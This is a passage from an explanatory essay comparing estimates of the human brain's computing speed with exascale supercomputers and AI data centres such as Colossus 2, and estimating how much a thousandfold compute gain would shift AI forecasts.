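The biggest disagreement with Kurzweil is about how often neurons fire. Some can fire more than 100 times a second, but they rarely do, because firing takes energy. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation that if neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fired 1.8 times a second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active neurons, so recordings can overstate the average rate. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Carlsmith therefore assumes that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. At once a second, Kurzweil's estimate comes to 10^14 calculations a second.

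Kurzweil's figure of 200 calculations per second for each connection is closer to a maximum than an average. In 2005 he based the same rate on the five milliseconds a connection needs to reset. The rate makes more sense for a program that updates every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a signal has arrived, than for one that does arithmetic only when a neuron fires.

The factor of 100 in Carlsmith's high figure allows for processes that a single addition leaves out, such as how a neuron combines its inputs and the changes in synapse strength that underlie learning. Kurzweil once allowed 1,000 calculations per signal for interactions in the branches where neurons receive inputs, which raised his figure to 10^19.

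Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and concedes that his choice of experts may have favoured low estimates. Many authors have arrived at figures near 10^16, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of them did the same multiplication with slightly different inputs, so an error in the method would affect all of their results.

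### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec avoided counting synapses by starting from a part of the brain whose job engineers could already imitate. The retina, at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement. It reports on about a million points in the image, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second.

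In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) estimated the whole brain at 10^14 instructions a second by scaling up from the retina, since the brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume.

Moravec's estimate depends heavily on his choice to scale by volume. He gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, so scaling by neuron count would have given 10^12. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls scaling by neuron count in an earlier version and getting 10^13, presumably from different counts. The retina may also do more than detect edges and movement. Carlsmith notes that some newer models of retinal neurons point to higher numbers, though he gives them little weight.

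Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on the future of technology, made a similar comparison in 2019 using speech recognition, translation and image recognition. He concluded that a petaflop machine probably equals or exceeds the brain's basic capacity.

### Simulating the brain in more detail

Sandberg and Bostrom asked how much computing it would take to emulate a particular brain, copying its structure closely enough for the copy to behave like the original. The answer depends on the level of detail. A model that lumps neurons into 100 million groups needs 10^15 FLOP/s. One that tracks individual neurons and synapses needs 10^18 according to their table, but Carlsmith points out that the factors listed beside that figure (10^15 connections, 10 FLOP each, 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10^19.

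The next level divides every neuron into thousands of compartments and calculates the electrical state of each:

10^15 compartments × 10^3 FLOP × 10^4 steps a second = 10^22 FLOP/s.

Adding the concentrations of chemicals in each compartment raises the figure to 10^25, and tracking single molecules raises it to 10^43. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to be somewhere between individual neurons (10^18) and chemical concentrations (10^25). An exaflop machine is at the bottom of that range.

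These figures are so much higher than Moravec's because an emulation has to reproduce how the brain works, while an AI system only has to do the same tasks. Similarly, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more arithmetic than doing the calculator's sums directly.

Physics also sets a rough upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 10^22 bits a second. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, but he finds related ones persuasive and puts the chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

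If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses 0.02 pJ per FLOP. Frontier, which needed 19 pJ per FLOP in 2022, would use about 19 kilowatts to match that rate.

### Speed, memory and communication

The brain has no floating-point units, so it may not have a speed in FLOP/s. Carlsmith compares asking for one to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. There is no single answer, but an engineer can still work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge across the same river. Carlsmith similarly estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, though a more efficient design might need fewer.

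A machine also needs enough memory and fast access to it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of individual neurons needs 8 petabytes of storage. Frontier has about 10 petabytes of memory, so the model would just fit, but only half of that memory is the fast kind on its GPUs.

The speed of memory access is a bigger problem. A program that adds up signals uses each synapse's strength once and then has to fetch another. The HPCG benchmark, which solves sparse equations, works in much the same way, and Frontier manages only 14 petaflops (1.4 × 10^16 operations per second) on it. That is slightly more than the figure Angelica used for the brain, so Angelica's hundredfold margin almost disappears on such work. Against Carlsmith's 10^15, Frontier would still be 14 times as fast as a brain, though signals between neurons may be less regular than HPCG's grid and slow it down further.

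AI Impacts has tried to measure the brain by communication instead of arithmetic. It uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), from a test in which a computer explores a large random network and counts the connections it follows. In the brain, the equivalent is a signal crossing a synapse. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) assumes 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 signals a second, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The American supercomputer Sequoia held the 2014 record of 0.23 × 10^14 TEPS, just above the bottom of the brain's estimated range.

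AI Impacts then converted TEPS to FLOP/s using the ratio between the two in eight supercomputers, and got 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The conversion may be out of date because arithmetic speed has grown faster than communication speed, so a modern machine probably needs more FLOP/s to reach the same TEPS.

The table shows how one exaflop compares with each estimate.

| Estimate | Method | FLOP/s for one brain | One exaflop is |
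|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | 10,000 times as much |
| Carlsmith, judgement | several methods | 10^15 | 1,000 times as much |
| Carlsmith, range | counting signals | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10 to 100,000 times as much |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | counting signals | 2 × 10^16 | 50 times as much |
| AI Impacts | communication | 0.9 to 34 × 10^16 | 3 to 110 times as much |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | emulating neurons and synapses | 10^18 | the same |
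| Sandberg and Bostrom | emulating electrical compartments | 10^22 | a ten-thousandth |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | emulating chemical concentrations | 10^25 | a ten-millionth |

An exaflop is above all the estimates for doing the brain's tasks, but below all those for copying the brain in finer detail than whole neurons. AI only needs to do the tasks, so an exaflop is probably enough arithmetic. But 10^16 is one guess from the middle of a very wide range, so the "100 times" in the 2010 article could as easily have been 10 or 10,000.

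### Dettmers's case from physical limits

Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run AI models efficiently, thinks the brain is far more powerful than any computer. In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015), he followed a signal through a neuron step by step and compared each stage with a convolutional network, a type of AI model used mainly for images. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^21 FLOP/s, or a thousand exaflops, including calculations inside neurons' branches. He concluded that a technological singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human control or understanding, was unlikely this century.

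That conclusion also requires computers to stop improving well before they reach 10^21. In an online comment about five years later, Dettmers explained why he thinks they will:

- No one can build structures smaller than atoms.
- A given area of chip can shed only so much heat.
- Smaller structures come out of the factory with more defects.
- Signals cannot travel faster than light, so beyond a certain size a cluster of chips loses speed as it grows.

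He thought a hundredfold improvement was realistic and anything more was "wishful thinking", though he allowed that neural networks that split more easily across many chips might gain another factor of 10 to 100. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that never makes silly mistakes a competent person would avoid. He largely agreed with a colleague's more optimistic forecast if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average.

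Critics have mostly attacked the brain estimate. Steven Byrnes, in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, rejects the claim that the brain's algorithms need at least 10^21 FLOP/s, and in December 2025 he added that he was more confident of this than ever. Dettmers needs a minimum for the computation required to show that AGI is out of reach, but adding up everything that happens in a neuron gives something closer to a maximum, since a programmer may find a shortcut that evolution missed. Critics also object that he assumes neurons fire about 200 times a second, which would be at least 200 times too high at Carlsmith's rates.

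Dettmers has a stronger argument about hardware. Kogge and Dally also see no way to reach 10^21 FLOP/s, a zettaflop, with 64-bit arithmetic. But a model of the brain would hardly need 64 bits, since Carlsmith cites estimates of synapse precision that range from under one bit to about five. The AI machine Lux can reach 40 exaflops on 4-bit numbers, so 25 such machines could in theory perform 10^21 operations a second. It is unclear whether they could exchange data fast enough to work as one brain, and communication is the part of Dettmers's argument that has held up best.

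Dettmers returned to the subject in the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). Dan Fu, of the cloud company Together AI, replied that engineers leave much of current chips' speed unused. Designing software and hardware together could bring the next tenfold gain, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). The two men debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (January 2026), where Dettmers stressed the resources needed to move data between memory and processor.

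Fu's reply is a good answer to the claim that progress is about to stop. But even if Fu is right, that alone would not close a thousandfold gap, so anyone who thinks matching the brain takes 10^21 operations per second still has reason to side with Dettmers. If it takes only 10^15 or 10^16, today's machines are already fast enough and the physical limits matter much less.

### Running a mind and training one

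All these estimates are for the computing needed to run a system that already has a brain's abilities. Somebody has to create that system first, which in modern AI means training it by running it over and over while adjusting it.

Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image. Training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, played about five million games against itself in training.

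If training a brain-like system takes a billion times as much computing as running it for one second, then training takes as much computing as running the system for about 32 years, which is not far from the time a person takes to become an experienced professional. This is a rough illustration, since the choice of one second is arbitrary and the ratio varies widely between systems.

| FLOP/s to run the system | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on a sustained exaflop |
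|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 12 days |
| 10^16 | 10^25 | 4 months |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | 32 years |

If running a human brain takes an exaflop, an exaflop machine can run it only in real time, so educating it would take as long as educating a person. If a petaflop is enough, the same machine could run the brain a thousand times faster and educate it in less than two weeks.

Twelve days would be enough only if the engineers already knew what to train. A child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while engineers have to find a workable design by trial and error. At about 12 days each, 1,000 full-size attempts would occupy an exaflop machine for 32 years. Testing ideas on smaller models would save much of that time, but finding a workable design may still take far more computation than the final training run.

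In 1998, Moravec expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to learn from large sets of examples. The makers would then copy the results into millions of cheap machines. A single expensive training run can pay for itself many times over because its results can be copied, unlike what a human pupil learns.

### Is hardware necessary, and is it enough?

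People who make the brain comparison usually defend it by saying that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. Angelica's remark about software amounts to this, and Kurzweil gave the software problem a chapter of his 2005 book. This cautious claim is hard to dispute, since every program needs a computer fast enough to run it.

Estimates of the brain's computing speed don't establish the minimum speed a computer would need to match it. If an estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s is correct, a computer that fast would be enough with the right software, but a better method might need only a hundredth of that speed. Without a suitable program, even a computer far faster than the brain could be useless for this purpose.

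The nematode worm *C. elegans* is the best example of hardware without an algorithm. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which biologists had mapped by 1986. By Sandberg and Bostrom's formula for individual neurons, simulating it takes

7,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 7 × 10^7 FLOP/s,

less than a cheap phone can do. Yet in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its behaviour. A map of the connections does not include their strengths or what each cell does with its inputs.

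Better measurements may not be enough either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s. Although they could observe and alter every part of the chip, the methods did not reveal how it processes information.

In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of the brain, with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, on a cluster of 27 ordinary processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. Running the simulation in real time would have required about 4.2 million times the speed, or some 3.4 × 10^17 processor cycles a second. At one operation per cycle, that is roughly a third of an exaflop. But Izhikevich could not store the connections, so his program regenerated them whenever they were needed, and they did not reproduce the brain's actual wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom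 call the model "rather ill suited for brain emulation".

The record since 2010 is also evidence against any simple threshold of computing speed for matching a brain. Sequoia ran Linpack at 17 petaflops in 2013, above 10^16 operations per second, and Frontier exceeded 10^16 a hundredfold in 2022. Their owners used them for physics simulations, so the extra speed did not make them intelligent. The large gains in AI came from big training runs, mostly on other machines. Brain emulation has remained a tiny field, with fewer than 500 people working on it worldwide, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

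A weaker form of the hardware argument has held up much better. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, Moravec (1998) observed that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers' computers do, and predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. In 2020 a single Nvidia V100 GPU, which cost around $10,000, could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, Moravec's figure for the whole brain. AI did not change suddenly when chips reached that speed, but it improved greatly as researchers used more of them.

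More hardware can help even when nobody understands the algorithm, because training turns computing power and data into what Carlsmith calls "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". The software objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2010, though engineers still have to know what kind of system to train and what data to use.

In 1998 Moravec wrongly thought supercomputers were unlikely to be used for AI. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when real ones were plentiful. His own point about copying answers the question, and AI companies now buy machines that cost far more.

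## Is the computing behind modern AI exascale computing?

The largest AI data centres run far faster than an exaflop when they use the low-precision numbers common in AI training. They may also exceed an exaflop on Linpack, which uses 64-bit numbers, depending on which chips they contain. Their owners rarely run that test, so a comparison with the national machines has to start from the chips.

### From chips to flops

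Analysts usually give the size of an AI data centre in H100-equivalents, named after an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A site with a million H100-equivalents has the same peak speed as a million H100s, whatever hardware it contains. In November 2026 the largest known AI data centres had a combined total of 15.8 million H100-equivalents, ITPro reported, using figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

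NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 teraflops on 16-bit numbers. The chip reaches that speed only on matrices in which half the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern, because it can skip the zeros. AI companies rarely train models this way, so the relevant peak is half as high, or 989.5 teraflops. For all the sites together, that gives

15.8 × 10^6 × 9.895 × 10^14 = 1.56 × 10^22 FLOP/s,

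or a peak of about 15,600 exaflops at 16 bits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines the H100-equivalent by the chip's 8-bit speed, which is twice as high, so the conversion assumes that other chips also run half as fast on 16-bit numbers.

El Capitan is the best public machine to compare with these sites. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) put its peak 16-bit performance at 22% of that of Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI was running in March 2025. Epoch AI published the figures for Abilene and Colossus 2 at the end of November 2026.

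| Machine or site | H100-equivalents | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 44 | 30 |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 200 | 300 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 1,010 | 824 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,460 | 1,246 |

In press reports from mid-November, Colossus 2 and Abilene, the two largest sites by computing power, totaled about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, or 2,100 exaflops. Epoch AI then raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by a third, bringing the total to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 2,500 exaflops.

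Each of the two sites has a 16-bit peak above a zettaflop, the speed that Kogge and Dally thought out of reach in 64-bit arithmetic. Using 16-bit numbers accounts for part of this, but AI companies have also used far more electricity than any government would. Colossus 2 has 33 times El Capitan's 16-bit speed and 42 times its power. The power figures are not strictly comparable, since El Capitan's was measured during Linpack and Colossus 2's is the capacity of the site's computing hardware. Even so, nearly all of the difference in speed seems to come from a bigger electricity supply rather than better efficiency.

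Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt, including land and buildings. By that rule, Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion. The US Department of Energy capped the price of a machine in Frontier's generation at $600 million.

#### The same sites in 64-bit arithmetic

An H100 can do 67 teraflops of 64-bit matrix arithmetic, the kind that dominates Linpack. Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s (a version with more memory and the same arithmetic speed) in March 2025, so its 64-bit peak was

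200,000 × 67 × 10^12 = 1.34 × 10^19 FLOP/s,

or 13.4 exaflops. El Capitan, then first in the TOP500, has a peak of 2.8. Colossus was probably the fastest computer in the world by the scientists' own measure, and it does not appear in their top ten. How much of its peak it could have sustained on Linpack is unknown, because the test also depends on the network between the chips. Microsoft's Eagle, a machine built from H100s that does take part, is in seventh place, so the chips themselves are no obstacle.

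The same calculation would be unreliable for Colossus 2, because its H100-equivalents measure 8-bit speed and the ratio of 8-bit to 64-bit speed varies between AI chips. The ratio is 30 on an H100 and 63 on Oak Ridge's Lux.

### Counting chips from orbit

Companies seldom publish how many chips a site contains, so Epoch AI estimates the number largely from the cooling equipment. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the amount of heat the equipment can remove indicates how much power the computing hardware uses. Analysts estimate that amount by finding the cooling units in satellite images and counting and measuring their fans. They then infer the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases, and divide the total power by the power used by each chip and its share of the server to get the number of chips.

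Analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. The same method went badly wrong at Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, where the analysts mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which they recognised as impossible. They now expect a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Converting power to a number of chips adds further error.

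Epoch AI estimates that its list of sites covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, though some press reports treat the sites' total as the world's total. Dividing the sites' 15.8 million H100-equivalents by those shares gives a world total of about 34 million, with a plausible range of 20 to 53 million. The bottom of that range looks too low, because companies had already sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

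A data centre also differs from a supercomputer running a single program. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that operators can divide a site among many jobs and customers. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. Companies also need chips for experiments and for answering users' requests.

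### How long an exaflop machine would take to train a model

OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. The usual outside estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A machine that sustained one exaflop would need

2 × 10^25 ÷ 10^18 = 2 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 231 days. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the same machine would need about 16 years. These times are only as good as the estimates. If the true figure for GPT-4 is half or twice as large, the answer is anywhere from four months to fifteen.

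For a more recent size there is a projection. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, written in November 2025, extended the trend and found that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Suppose that run lasts 100 days, uses 8-bit numbers, and achieves 40% of peak speed, the average that Pilz and colleagues assume for training. It then takes

2.5 × 10^6 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 s = 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP.

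The result is proportional to each of those assumptions, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of three. It would be about 850 times the estimate for GPT-4.

A sustained exaflop, however, understates what a national machine could do for AI, because such machines are much faster at low-precision arithmetic. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, El Capitan would sustain 17.6 exaflops. It reached 16.7 on HPL-MxP, the low-precision version of Linpack, so the 40% assumption is at least plausible. The table applies the same percentage to Colossus 2.

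| Training run | Estimated FLOP | One sustained exaflop | El Capitan, 16-bit | Colossus 2, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 231 days | 13 days | 10 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 16 years | 11 months | 10 days |
| Projected run, late 2027 | 1.7 × 10^28 | 540 years | 31 years | 11 months |

El Capitan could have trained GPT-4 in two weeks and Grok 4 in a year, if its owners had devoted the whole machine to the job and the software had worked well. The projected run is too large for any public machine, and would occupy even Colossus 2 for most of a year if it used 16-bit numbers.

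### Where AI's thousandfold gains came from

The largest training runs grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024, according to an estimate that Pilz and colleagues use. Epoch AI now puts the growth at about 5 times a year. At these rates a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 to 4.8 years, compared with 14 years for the step from Roadrunner to Frontier.

Some of this growth comes from companies letting their largest runs go on longer, by a factor of 1.4 each year. Dividing 4.2 by 1.4 leaves 3.0 for the machines, which matches how much the largest company-owned machines sped up each year when each is counted at its fastest precision. At a fixed 16 bits they sped up by only 2.7 times a year, so lower precision contributed a factor of about 1.1. Pilz and colleagues attribute the rest in roughly equal parts to more chips and faster chips.

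Compounding these rates to a thousandfold increase gives the following split. The equal division between the first two rows is approximate because the measured machines included public ones.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Factor in a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.64 | 11 |
| Faster chips, at 16 bits | 1.64 | 11 |
| Shorter numbers | 1.11 | 1.7 |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 5 |
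| All together | 4.2 | about 1,000, in 4.8 years |

Better chips, including those that run faster by using numbers with fewer bits, account for a factor of about 18. Buying more chips and running them longer accounts for the remaining factor of 55.

The gains in two of the rows cannot continue for long. Halving the length of the numbers gives a gain of about a factor of two, and a company that already trains with 8-bit numbers can do this only three more times before it reaches a single bit. A three-month run can become five times as long only once, and its design would be out of date by the end of the 15 months.

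#### Money and electricity

The table leaves out money because money pays for the chips. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to early 2025, the speed of the ten leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9 times and their power 2.0 times. At those rates, a machine a thousand times as fast would arrive after seven and a half years. Its hardware would cost about 125 times as much, and it would draw nearly 190 times the power. Each dollar would buy only about eight times as much speed.

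By contrast, the builders of government supercomputers waited 25 years for transistors to improve. Frontier was a million times as fast on Linpack as ASCI Red, the teraflop machine of 1997, but drew only 26 times as much power. AI companies have not waited for better transistors, because they expect to sell what their machines produce. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which better AI attracts users and investment, which pay for the next, larger machine.

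The same cycle moved the largest machines from public to private ownership. Companies' share of the AI computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers. The real shift may be larger, because governments tend to be more open about their machines than companies are.

Growth has sped up since the earlier study's data ended. Colossus 2 has about seven times the computing power that Colossus had 20 months earlier, a gain of more than threefold per year. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the earlier study. The starting point makes this growth look slightly faster than it is, because Colossus was itself an unusually large step.

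### What the exascale programmes gave AI

In January 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a public machine with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, more than any other leading machine had. AI companies also used the V100, which made up over 90% of the AI computing power that Pilz and colleagues counted for 2019 to 2021. Government laboratories were important early customers for large GPU machines, but they bought them mainly for physics and chemistry.

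AI's later growth is harder to trace to the exascale programmes. The Department of Energy helped pay for the research behind AMD's processors, but Frontier's GPU, the MI250X, had a minority share of AI computing in the early 2020s. Most AI companies used Nvidia's A100 and H100 or Google's own chips. The programmes' clearest effect on AI hardware was to help AMD become a second supplier of large GPUs.

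AI chips and exascale supercomputers also share memory technology, though it isn't obvious which field influenced the other. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its high-bandwidth memory, and each GPU package in Frontier can read 3.27. But at its 16-bit peak, the H100 performs about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number, compared with about 70 for Frontier on Linpack. A training program must therefore reuse each number even more often than Linpack does.

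Cooling and assembly carried over more directly. HPE, which built all three American exaflop machines, now sells data centres devoted to training and running AI, which the industry calls AI factories. Two of them became the most powerful TOP500 systems in Canada and Central Asia in November 2025, according to HPE (2025). By HPE's own account, the liquid cooling in its machines goes back to Cray, the supercomputer maker it bought in 2019. AI machines need such cooling because a single H100 chip can give off up to 700 watts of heat.

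Networks have carried over least from exascale machines to AI systems. The American exaflop machines use HPE's Slingshot, while Eagle uses Nvidia's InfiniBand. HPE also built Lux for Oak Ridge, but used a network from AMD instead of Slingshot.

#### Language models on public machines

Frontier can train large language models about as efficiently as commercial machines can. In 2023 Sajal Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge tested it with models of 22 billion, 175 billion and a trillion weights. Training ran at about 38%, 36% and 32% of the GPUs' peak speed, slightly below the 40% that Pilz and colleagues take as typical. A trillion-weight model is too big for the memory of any one GPU, so the engineers had to divide it among many and coordinate them. They used 3,072 GPUs for it, less than a tenth of the machine. They wanted to find the best way to divide the work, and did not finish training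 the trillion-weight model.

Public machines can't compete with AI companies, mostly because they are too small and too many people share them. The newest, Lux, has an 8-bit peak equal to that of about 10,000 H100s. At 40% of peak, the whole machine would take 29 days to train GPT-4 and two years to train Grok 4. But users share the machine. They get 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one of its 500-odd computers running for an hour), and about half of those hours go to AMD, as The Vanguard USA reports from Oak Ridge's announcement.

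The other half goes to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme from November 2025 that applies AI to scientific research. Its founding order calls for AI models trained on the government's scientific data, and for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research, according to Tom's Hardware. The programme also gets some of the time on existing machines, including Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory. Its models can be useful even if they are much smaller than Grok 4, because they only have to be good at one branch of science.

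### What AI demand takes from public machines

AI data centres and national laboratories buy from the same few suppliers. NVIDIA counted its own technology in more than 400 of the TOP500 machines in June 2026, and 291 of the 500 had GPUs or similar chips by November. A laboratory that wants a new machine has to compete for chips, memory and factory time with companies that can spend a hundred times as much.

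The organisers of the TOP500 attribute the record low number of new machines in November 2026 to this competition. According to ITPro, they say memory and other parts have become hard to get because the largest cloud companies dominate the market. Five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing by 2.5 times a year.

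The organisers also describe a shift "from capability systems to capacity systems", meaning from machines for one very hard problem at a time to machines for large numbers of smaller jobs. This description fits data centres that process users' questions. It fits training much less well, because a training run on 100,000 chips that must constantly exchange results is a single job as demanding as any in science.

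The difference in scale was already large a year earlier. One newcomer to the November 2025 list had a 64-bit peak of 251.2 petaflops, 17% of all the new capacity on it (The Next Platform, 2025), so the newcomers together added about 1.5 exaflops. About 22,000 H100s would supply that much 64-bit speed, and xAI installed 100,000 chips of this type at Colossus between September 2024 and February 2025.

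AI demand is probably not the only reason for the slow turnover, though. The November 2020 list, published two years before ChatGPT set off the rush for AI chips, also had the fewest new machines since the ranking began, and TOP500 (2020) already described a flattening growth curve. The list's combined speed still grew by 9% in that half-year, about twice the 4.4% growth in the latest one. Public budgets and slower improvement in chips had begun to hold supercomputers back before AI companies started competing for the hardware, and the shortage has made these limits worse. Oak Ridge's next large machine, Discovery, is due for delivery in 2028.

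## How many years would a thousandfold gain move AI forecasts?

A sudden thousandfold gain in computing power would bring an AI forecast forward by two and a half to twenty years. The figure depends mainly on how fast computing power was already growing, because a gain that would have come soon anyway saves little time.

### The shift formula

Many AI forecasts have the same basic form. The forecaster assumes that some amount of training compute, T, is enough for a certain kind of AI, and that the largest training run grows by a factor of g every year. If the largest run today uses C FLOP, then the largest run in t years will use C × g^t. It reaches the threshold when

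C × g^t = T, so t = log(T/C) ÷ log g.

Now suppose that an unexpected breakthrough multiplies C by k, and that growth then continues at the old rate. The new wait is log(T/(kC)) ÷ log g. Subtracting it from the old one leaves

years gained = log k ÷ log g.

A thousandfold gain moves the forecast date by the same number of years whatever the threshold T, as long as T is at least a thousand times the size of the largest run. Suppose the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP and grows fivefold a year. It would reach a threshold of 10^32 FLOP in 7.2 years, or in 2.9 years with a thousandfold gain. It would reach 10^34 FLOP in 10 years, or in 5.7 with the same gain. The date moves by 4.3 years in both cases. If the threshold is less than a thousand times the largest run, the gain would cross it at once, and the date would move by less than 4.3 years.

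Under the formula, a forecaster who sets T a thousand times too low is wrong by the same number of years. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imagined conversations about AI forecasts, a fictional Hans Moravec argues this way in 1988. He expects human-level AI in about 2010, and says that even an error of three orders of magnitude is "just 10 years of Moore's Law". He assumes that computing power doubles every year, since a thousandfold gain takes about 10 doublings (log 1,000 ÷ log 2).

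### Which growth rate applies

| Growth per year | What grows at this rate | Years gained from a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | computing power that a fixed budget buys | 20.5 |
| 2.5 times | speed of the leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to early 2025 | 7.5 |
| 5 times | compute used in the largest training runs | 4.3 |
| 15 times | the same, counting better algorithms | 2.6 |

The first row applies to someone with a fixed budget who can only wait for cheaper chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, with a range of 1.25 to 1.47, so a thousandfold gain would save them 18 to 31 years of waiting. AI companies differ because they also buy more chips every year and run them for longer.

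The last row uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year, so each year a company needs only a third as much compute to reach the same performance. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold. This row suits forecasts that state a threshold in terms of today's methods, because better methods keep lowering the physical compute needed to reach it.

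Algorithmic progress is the least certain of these rates. Epoch AI's range is 2 to 6 times a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated 3.5 times a year from AI systems' performance on software tasks, but their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37. With fivefold growth in compute, effective compute would then grow between 10 and 185 times a year. A thousandfold gain would equal between 16 months and 3 years of growth, a much narrower range because the time depends on the logarithm of the growth rate.

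### When the formula does not apply

The formula assumes that the gain comes on top of the growth the forecaster already expected. Anyone who extends a line through past growth is already counting on unknown future inventions to continue it. A new invention should therefore change the forecast only if it raises computing power above that line. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec's 1988 book already extrapolated the speed of supercomputers and projected 10^13 operations a second by about 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in about 2001 according to the TOP500's records, although Yudkowsky gives 2008.

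The gain must also apply to the whole computation. If arithmetic becomes a thousand times faster but memory does not, k is the speedup of the training program as a whole, which may be close to 1. A gain confined to a single machine matters only if someone uses that machine for AI.

A shortage of something other than compute may delay a project. Suppose companies will have enough compute for some kind of AI in 2036 and enough training data in 2034. If compute grows fivefold a year, a thousandfold gain brings the compute date forward 4.3 years, to late 2031, but companies still won't have enough data until 2034, so the forecast moves by only two years. Power can also delay a project if faster chips use as much energy per operation as before.

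Meta's Llama 3.1 models provide some evidence for the data limit. Meta trained all three sizes on the same text, so the larger ones had more compute but no more data. Whitfill and colleagues found that the models' performance on software tasks rose with compute but levelled off towards the top. They think the fixed data may explain this, and the relationship between compute and performance was closer to a straight line when they adjusted for it.

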